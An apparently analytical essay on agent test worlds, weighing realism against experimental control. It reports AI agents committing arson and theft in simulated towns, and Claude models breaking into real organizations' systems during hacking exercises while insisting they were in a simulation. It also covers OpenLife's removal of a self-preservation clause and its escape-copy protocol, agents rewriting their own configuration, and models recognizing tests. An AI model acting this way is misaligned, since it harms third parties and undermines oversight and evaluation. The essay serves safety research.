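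|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

Grok's rate falls sharply in the mixed town, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of living with other models from the effect of role. Grok played all ten roles in its own town and only three in the mixed one. The conflict mediator and the resource strategist carry out most of the attacks in the violent opening that the paper quotes from the Grok town, and Gemini played both roles in the mixed town. Roles, or at least individual agents, make a large difference, since the three Gemini agents in the mixed town had rates of 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6, a much wider spread than the gap between Gemini's averages in its own town and the mixed one. A fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both towns.

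The rise in violations by Claude agents received the most attention, and it comes from one agent on one day. Kade, the risk researcher, committed no violations in the Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent named Flora repeatedly burned down buildings, including Kade's home and the library twice each. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Those were the only three violations in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents. Emergence AI describes this as Claude agents adopting coercive tactics and suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

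One episode is weak evidence that company made a difference. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town. If the other nine agents there were about as active, the ten took about 18,000 actions in total. If company made no difference and the episode was equally likely to follow any action, it would still have happened in the mixed town about 31% of the time.

Retaliation explains the episode at least as well as a change of norms. Kade acted against the agent that had burned its home, and nobody in the Claude town gave it such a reason. A researcher could test the two explanations with a scripted arsonist. In some runs the arsonist would burn the Claude agent's home, and in others it would burn only strangers' homes and go unpunished. If the agent stole only in the first set of runs, and only from the arsonist, it would be retaliating. If it began stealing from bystanders in the second set,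 it would be picking up a norm. Vaid's planted records separated suspected causes in the same way.

The counts are uncertain too. The paper's breakdown for the mixed town adds up to 237 violations, while the company's article gives 352 crimes. The breakdown lists 28 acts of arson by Flora, but another passage in the paper gives 56. Kade's three violations appear to include its threat, although threats are not crimes by the paper's definition.

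### One published run for each population

Akkil and colleagues ran each population "several times", without giving the number, and report one run they consider representative. They write that exact numbers varied but the overall behavior was consistent. If "several" means three, an outcome that occurs in 80% of runs would appear in all three about half the time. They also assigned labels such as "collapse" themselves.

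In its list of limitations, Emergence World makes no statistical claims about which model is better, treats its observations as illustrations rather than causal claims, and notes that the experiment used cheap models instead of each company's best. Fortune (2026) nevertheless presented the experiment as a way to see what kind of world each model builds.

All six researchers work for Emergence AI, which, as Tech Monitor notes, builds agents and the systems that coordinate them for businesses. The company concludes from the experiment that neural networks alone cannot reliably keep agents within bounds, and that future systems need formally verified safety controls. That may be right, but the experiment didn't compare towns with and without such controls. All agents were able to commit the same crimes, so the town whose agents most clearly obeyed the rules against violence, theft and arson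 did so because of how its model behaved.

### Six agents on a budget

*OpenLife* describes an attempt to move artificial life out of closed worlds altogether. Its team includes Masumori and Ikegami, who ran the Sugarscape study. Six agents have run online since March 2026, and the paper covers about twelve weeks. Two run on Claude, two on Gemini, one on GPT-5.4 and one on a small open model. They have no assigned task. Each agent pays for its model calls from a budget and counts as dead when the money runs out.

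A language model keeps nothing between sessions, so the software around it has to provide the agent's continuity. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent. The software then shows it text files in which it has described who it is and how it should act. The agent can rewrite these files, so it helps write the instructions for its next session.

Its memory is a network of short statements. A language model links related statements by meaning and labels each link with its type and strength, so a submission can be linked to its later rejection even if the two share few words. In a small test with twelve questions, answers found through this network scored 2.53 out of 3 for relevance. Giving the model an index of the entire memory scored 2.36 and used 28 times as much text. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance, but using less text saves money for an agent that pays for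 what it reads. Other processes suggest actions, produce written evaluations of how recent ones turned out, and build missing tools.

OpenLife runs on OpenClaw, a publicly available platform for AI assistants. OpenClaw's standard prompt describes the agent as a personal assistant and includes the instruction "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". It also encourages the agent to stay silent unless someone addresses it. In late April, the researchers removed these instructions and instead described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". They also changed the labels in its conversation records from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other".

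### What the OpenLife agents did

At first, one agent woke every five minutes and used most of its daily budget just waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it named itself sami and rewrote its self-description as a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". Another agent, liv, accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent the email. No disaster followed, and the agents began recording how much they trusted each contact.

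The researchers later built a system in which agents vouch for each other's continued existence. They also devised a protocol called Escape Pod, which allows an encrypted copy of an agent to move elsewhere once the group agrees that its host machine has died. They write that they have not seen agents try to bypass containment, but that this does not guarantee safety. The researchers can halt any agent, but the safety of that arrangement still depends on whether the other agents would treat a halted machine as dead and let the copy move.

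The agents began with a balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before it ran out. From May 9 the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. Around day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays. Because of the allowance, the agents faced a real threat of death for only part of the run, so their behavior after May 9 is poor evidence of what agents do when they must earn their survival.

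The main quantitative result is that the agents became less reactive. The researchers counted a Discord message as spontaneous if nobody had sent one in the previous 15 minutes, and the share of spontaneous messages rose steeply after the prompt changed. But the old prompt had told agents to stay silent unless addressed, and removing that instruction would produce more spontaneous messages even from an agent with no interest in its own survival. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate emergence from the effect of the new description. They also changed several other things during the run, often because the agents asked.

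The six agents' writing outside conversations also grew more distinct, measured by how well a program could tell the agents apart by content. This might reflect their different histories or merely their different models. Two agents share a Claude model and two share a Gemini model, so the researchers could check whether agents within a pair grew apart as much as agents from different pairs.

People opened accounts for the agents because websites require phone numbers and tests meant to keep out bots. People also repaired failures and installed changes. The researchers left the project's aims out of the prompt but did not hide them, so the agents could learn them, and several discussed the research. If an agent reads that it is artificial life and then writes about wanting to continue, it may be playing the role it was given.

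The researchers defend this openness as part of their method because they want to learn what such agents need by building it as the need arises. That is a reasonable way to explore, but it can't establish causes. Removing the clause against self-preservation from three agents two weeks before the other three would have been a small change, and it would have let the researchers compare the two groups during those weeks.

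### When the simulation was the real internet

OpenLife's designers deliberately connected their agents to the internet, but in other tests in 2026, agents reached it by mistake. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first scan had missed. It then searched much more widely and found no others as serious. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment of how the models had behaved.

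All four incidents occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompt instructed the model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompt also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

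In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into other parties' accounts and stopped once it concluded that they were real.

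At first, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgment in September. In its new assessment, Anthropic found what it calls biased reasoning, in that the models read evidence in ways that let them continue, and recklessness, in that they pursued the task even when it could cause harm. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the exercise.

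The evidence came from rerunning the models from points in the original records, with some details changed. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when given added hints that nobody had authorized it. The research model had stopped in its original record but continued the attack in most reruns, so the original record alone would have made it look safer than it was.

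This is strong evidence that a sincere mistake does not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. It is weaker evidence about what the model believed. Anthropic says its measurements of the model's internal activity only "weakly" suggest a mismatch with what the model wrote. Anthropic was also judging its own product, though it has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to investigate.

Anthropic has since tightened its test environments and monitoring, set requirements for partners that run models without safeguards, and added tests that imitate the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also reassigned teams to security work until they met set criteria. A type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model insisted that it was in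 a simulation and the monitor also accepted this.

Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but some tests need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, again without the usual safeguards. The model took a series of unauthorized actions there too.

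### What a live connection adds and costs

Agents connected to the outside world encounter things that a designer would probably not think to include. Nobody on the OpenLife team wrote the email that fooled liv, so its success is better evidence of how such agents handle strangers than a scripted trick would be. The benefit is harder to find in Emergence World. Akkil and colleagues measured eleven aspects of each town, none of which concerned how agents responded to weather, news or the web. They concede that live signals make it harder to trace behavior to a cause, and note that an experimenter can turn the signals off.

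Researchers can easily recover some of the lost repeatability by recording weather and news once and replaying them in every run, since neither depends on what the agents do. But a recording can't supply a stranger's reply, a website's response or a sale once the agent does something new, because these depend on the agent's earlier actions. Companies also withdraw old models, which may make exact repetition impossible even in a closed world.

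The danger comes mainly from what agents can send out. Tierra's programs ran on a virtual computer that had no instruction for sending anything. A town with recorded news and no outgoing connection would be nearly as well protected, though its agents could not meet a real stranger. With a live connection, some of the harm from a mistake falls on people who haven't agreed to take part.

Rerunning a recorded incident gives researchers some experimental control. Anthropic could change one piece of evidence and see whether the attack continued, much as Lenski and colleagues reversed one mutation in Avida. But this method only works after an incident has happened. When Anthropic instead built an imitation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after stating that their surroundings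 were simulated. They were right, so the result doesn't show how often they would act this way on the real internet.

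## Choosing between realism and controllability

Anthropic could rerun its imitation of the Mythos 5 incident as often as it liked, but the newer models' output described it as a simulation. A test on the live internet would have avoided that problem but put strangers at risk again. Designers of test worlds all face a similar choice, though making a test more realistic often reduces control less than one would expect.

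### The cases side by side

The table lists one or two main experiments from each case. An experimenter can replay a run if the same starting point and random numbers produce the same history.

| World | Who sets the goal | Replay | Independent runs | One cause varied alone | Agents can detect the test | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Nobody | Yes | Several | Yes | No | Virtual computer that can't send anything out |
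| BFF soup | Nobody | Yes | 1,000 | Yes | No | Virtual computer |
| Avida (EQU) | Experimenter, through rewards | Yes | 50 per main condition | Yes, down to one mutation | No, but Ofria's organisms reacted to test inputs | Virtual computer |
| Evolved creatures and GenProg | Fitness function | Usually | Uncounted | Yes | No | Simulator, but one GenProg program deleted the scorer's files |
| Lausanne robots | Score for food and poison | Yes, in simulation | 20 per condition | Yes | No | Simulator and a small arena |
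| Sensorimotor Lenia | Search program's targets | Yes | 10 | Yes | No | Grid of numbers |
| Harvard's Beach world | Nobody | Not exactly | 4 per condition, plus 192 | Yes, by comparing many runs | No | Simulator |
| Sugarscape with language models | Mostly nobody; one test set a task | Same prompt, varying answers | About 6 per condition | Yes, but seldom tried | Possibly | Closed grid |
| Vaid's coding teams | Task and written rules | Same record, varying answers | Usually 84 agents per condition | Yes | Possibly | Closed tasks |
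| Emergence World | Roles, needs and prompt | No | One published per population | Possible, but tried only for the choice of models | Possibly | Simulated town with live news |
| OpenLife | Nobody; a budget limits survival | No | 1 | No, several things changed at once | Agents could read about the project | Live internet; researchers can halt agents |

Control generally gets worse toward the bottom of the table, where the agents are more realistic, but realism isn't always the reason. Rounding on graphics processors prevents exact replays of the Beach world. Emergence World's designers could have published more runs. Vaid's agents were at least as realistic as the residents of Emergence World and did more realistic work, yet Vaid could show dozens of them the same record with one feature changed.

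### Where realism costs control, and where it doesn't

Realism reduces control when it comes from people outside the experiment, because researchers can't make a stranger answer the same email twice. Realism and control also conflict in automated audits, where a language model called the auditor follows a plan for a situation meant to tempt the tested model. The auditor plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions.

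In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft four versions of every step, revise each one twice, and use the version that a copy of the tested model judged most like real use. To measure realism, they showed the tested model an audit and a genuine conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would pick the audit half the time. The rate at which it picked the audit rose from 10% to 26% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 1% to 6% with GPT-5.5.

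The audits also strayed further from their plans. Ahlqvist and colleagues expected this, because steps that make an audit more realistic usually follow the plan less closely. Audits of GPT-5.5 strayed most, because its feedback took the scenario's purpose into account only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. Realism still improved in the scenarios where the auditor kept to the plan, so realism and following the plan conflict only partly.

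Realism and control can improve together when researchers start from a real record instead of inventing one. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them for up to three exchanges. The auditor led the tested model into one of three situations, such as needing to change a locked file or finding a colleague's login details. A judge model then compared the results with other real sessions and picked the continuations as more realistic 42% of the time. The rate was 43% for the sessions they came from and 29% for audits invented from scratch.

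All three tested models started from the same 100 sessions, so the choice of sessions can't explain the differences between them. Lim and Neo could also change a single feature. When they added a written rule against bypassing file locks, two models stopped entirely, while Kimi K3 sometimes continued. The realism comparison covers only ten of the sessions, though, and most of the misbehavior was mild. Ordinary coding sessions rarely give models a chance to do serious harm, so this method is harder to use for the behavior that worries researchers most.

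### Cannell's simbox

Agents might also fail to recognize a test because they know nothing about the world the testers live in. Jacob Cannell proposed testing agents this way in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). A simbox, short for simulation sandbox, is a closed simulated world where agents grow up, learn, cooperate and compete. The agents have no concept of a computer or a simulation, and their world has magic in place of technology.

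Cannell defines alignment as the degree to which an agent steers the world the way other agents would if they could. Designers create situations in which the agents' interests diverge, and panels of people score what the agents do. The agents never see the scores. In the final test, one agent gains enough power to decide everyone's fate. It can give up its life to resurrect the others and grant them lasting power, or keep permanent power at their expense. The testers could also copy the losers out of several such worlds and let them choose which winner's world to live in.

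A simbox tests designs for minds rather than individual agents. Developers would take a design that passes and train it again with knowledge of our world, so Cannell thinks the approach could require as little as one extra training run. His main worry is that agents might come to believe in divine judgment, because an agent that expects a reward in an afterlife has a selfish reason to be kind. He concedes that people have repeatedly developed such beliefs, but takes Confucianism and Greek philosophy as signs that a society can do without them.

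Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), strongly supports preparing for simbox tests, but mainly as an extra layer of protection. Keeping the agents ignorant contains them but also makes their world unlike ours, so the same training method might produce aligned agents in the simbox and misaligned ones outside it. Cannell replies that people born in the year 0 and in the year 2000 hardly seem to differ in alignment, though they know very different things, and that a useful method should survive a change of that size. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because people in both periods had the same kind of brain and none of them suddenly learned that they were software that could be copied.

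Byrnes would trust a simbox more to test a theory that predicts how alignment could fail than to tinker until something passes. Cannell expects to settle mostly for tinkering, because most progress in deep learning came that way. But tinkering brings back the problem that Ofria had in Avida. Cannell expects to avoid deception because the agents cannot learn from the judges' scores, but the designers still do. If they keep the best-scoring designs over many rounds, they select for whatever passes, including designs whose agents are kind only under simbox conditions.

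*Blog post review* (2022), a response to the proposal, raises the concern that a small world with few resources might make agents less ambitious than they would be in ours. Cannell answers that nearly all the computing power goes into the agents' minds, so a world that appears vast and crowded would need little more of it.

Models trained on human text can't take this test as Cannell describes it, because their training data covers computers, simulations and safety tests. He advises against putting an agent that has absorbed much of the internet into a simbox, since it might escape and its awareness could spoil the test. Developers could train a model only on text from before the computer age, but the results would be evidence about that model's design rather than the models companies now deploy. Researchers can still apply one part of the proposal to current models by giving an agent power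 over others and judging how it uses that power, without letting the scores influence its training.

### How well current models recognize tests

Instructions that describe a real deployment don't stop models from estimating a substantial chance that they are being evaluated. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models given such instructions put that chance at 15% to 55%.

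How aware a model seems of being tested depends on how researchers measure it. Counting how often the model mentions a test misses suspicions it doesn't state. Asking it to tell tests from real use may reveal an ability it doesn't use unprompted. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, credits Needham and colleagues (2025) with first measuring it systematically. They found that models could tell tests from real use better than chance.

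Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models examined. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would correctly identify which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models contain information that distinguishes the two, but not that they use it. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely mentioned being tested in what they wrote during its specification-gaming tasks, though it considers silent awareness likely in some cases.

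A model that mentions tests less often than its predecessor may be just as good at recognizing them. In the UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases when it did not write out its reasoning first, compared with 12.7% for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.5 was slightly better at telling the sabotage tests from real use when asked.

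Souly and colleagues also separated two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. The surroundings may look fake, or the task may be one the model would seldom meet in real use. They took ordinary tasks that the institute's staff had given the coding assistant Claude Code and reran them in an imitation of it. The models could hardly tell these tests from the original sessions; the most accurate was right only 62% of the time. But they still recognized tests that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research.

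When the task itself leads a model to infer that it may be in a test, a more realistic environment can't prevent that inference. This may matter less for tasks the model also meets in real use, because it should be about as likely to make the same inference there. It is a problem for high-stakes tasks that current models rarely or never perform outside tests.

### Whether recognizing a test changes behavior

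If models behave well because they recognize tests, more realistic tests should reveal more misbehavior. In the audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, models talked less about being tested when the audits were more realistic, although GPT-5.5 had rarely mentioned it to begin with. Scores for concerning behavior rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5.

The situations in the audits had changed too. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, that it took when it found documented wrongdoing and could not reach anyone responsible. The realistic audits no longer produced such situations. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests, but it went along with harm that was part of routine work. Because the situations changed along with the realism, the change in behavior doesn't show how much awareness contributed.

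Other evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently. Even so, awareness can make a result unusable. An outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

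The UK institute faced this problem when it investigated its own incident with Mythos 5. During a hacking exercise, the model had attacked a software project run by a real person unconnected to it, and stated that this person was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises with a similar temptation. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Three newer Claude models did so in 1% or less.

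The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the apparent rapid progress comes from better alignment and how much from greater awareness of being tested.

The researchers distinguish a model's suspicion that it is in an alignment test from its belief that its surroundings are simulated, because the two can bias results in opposite directions. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, while one that believes nobody can get hurt may behave worse. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its 32% misbehavior rate hard to interpret. The researchers still advise taking such misbehavior seriously, partly because Mythos 5 had called a real person simulated.

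They also resumed the original incident from a summary of the model's earlier work, simulating the results of its actions so that none could reach the internet. They gave the model up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the exercise. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the summary also included an instruction not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. If its answers reflect what it believed, a sincere mistake can't fully explain these attacks, just as it can't fully explain Anthropic's own incident.

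### Creativity and control in open-ended worlds

In all these tests, the researchers knew what misbehavior to look for. An open-ended world could produce kinds nobody had thought of, but its open-endedness also makes it hard to control.

Hughes and colleagues argue for pursuing open-endedness. They believe an AI system must be open-ended to get far beyond human knowledge, and that it can't do so by learning from a fixed collection of what people have already produced.

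Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between creativity and control with two societies that pursue the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, while in the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share. The free society is likely to make more discoveries, including weapons it would be better off without. Evidence that people can steer creative systems is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to solve one problem did great ecological damage without solving it. The fox breeders could observe tameness and choose the parents of each generation, whereas nobody could control the toads that way once they were loose. This difference favors studying open-ended systems in closed worlds where researchers can observe and intervene.

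Sheth and colleagues argue that safety research has to come before deployment. A safety check covers what a system has produced so far, and an open-ended system will later produce things that are harder to predict. They cite an agent on OpenClaw, the platform OpenLife uses, that began deleting its user's emails after the software condensed its memory and lost an instruction to ask first. Another OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration, and people noticed the change in its behavior only two weeks later. A single test before deployment could easily have missed either problem.

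They also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third. Their definition of open-endedness, borrowed from Hughes and colleagues, doesn't imply this. It measures novelty against an observer who has stopped learning, whereas an overseer can keep learning. A better overseer might make a system safer without slowing it down or making its products less novel. The argument against relying on a single test is much stronger.

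Sheth and colleagues caution that cooperation in controlled settings may not last in less constrained ones, in response to critics who expect it to emerge in open-ended systems without outside control. They also address the objection that caution would hold back useful discoveries, replying that they are concerned with unconstrained deployment where failures could be severe or irreversible, and that weaker guarantees may be acceptable in art or games. Their position leaves room for well-contained open-ended testbeds. Ecoffet and colleagues likewise recommend studying control in representative, low-stakes systems before the problem becomes critical.

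### A staged design

A researcher can begin with as much control as possible and add realism only to study behavior worth pursuing. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether language-model agents mislead colleagues when they benefit from it. The first test could be a small simulated company in which four agents each run a storeroom and fill orders. Every evening the agents report their stock, and any agent running short can take items from a colleague who reports a surplus. Their intended task is to fill as many of the company's orders as possible, and their instructions require accurate reports.

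A single setting controls whether the agents have a conflict of interest, as in the experiments with the Lausanne robots. When the conflict is off, each agent's bonus depends on how many orders the whole company fills. When it is on, the bonus depends only on the agent's own orders, so an agent that underreports its stock can keep more of it for itself. The researcher should test several wordings of the bonus rule to check whether one phrase causes the effect.

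The researcher checks the agents' reports against a ledger of the true stock, which the agents can't read or change. A run counts as underreporting if any report is at least ten items too low, a threshold the researcher sets beforehand. The ledger doesn't affect bonuses or which agents the researcher keeps, so nothing in the experiment rewards agents for merely looking honest.

Agents may also underreport because they miscount. A baseline measures this by keeping the individual bonuses but archiving the reports and making no transfers between storerooms, so an agent gains nothing from a low report. If low reports are just as common in the baseline, the conflict of interest is probably not the cause.

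The number of runs depends on how rare the behavior is. Each run is one complete history of the company, since agents in the same company influence each other. If underreporting arises in 5% of runs, the chance of missing it in $n$ runs is $0.95^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the researcher needs

$$0.95^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4,$$

which means 59 runs.

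Showing that the conflict causes underreporting takes more runs. If underreporting never happens with the conflict off, the researcher would expect 59 runs per condition to produce about three cases with the conflict on and none with it off, which is weak evidence ($p\approx0.24$ by Fisher's exact test). About 160 runs per condition would give roughly an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference.

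After each run, the researcher asks a copy of each agent whether it thinks it was in a test. The company looks equally artificial in both conditions, so awareness of being tested can explain a difference in behavior only if the conflict itself makes agents suspicious. Comparing the answers between conditions gives some evidence of whether it does.

If underreporting depends on the conflict, the researcher moves to a richer world. That world could start from real stockkeeping records, used with their owners' permission. An auditor would then continue the records, as in Lim and Neo's method. The switch, the ledger and the baseline stay the same. The tools return simulated results, so a false report can't reach a real supplier. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a similar step for agents trained in simulation, in which a second, more accurate simulation stands in for the real world.

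A behavior seen in the small world may disappear in the richer one. Perhaps the agents had treated the small company as a game, or perhaps the richer world gives them easier ways to fill orders. Adding the new features to the small world one at a time would help the researcher find which ones matter. The small world contains only the temptations its designer thought of, so a behavior that never appears there may still appear elsewhere. When something unexpected happens in the richer world or in real use, the researcher can recreate it in a small world and look for its cause.
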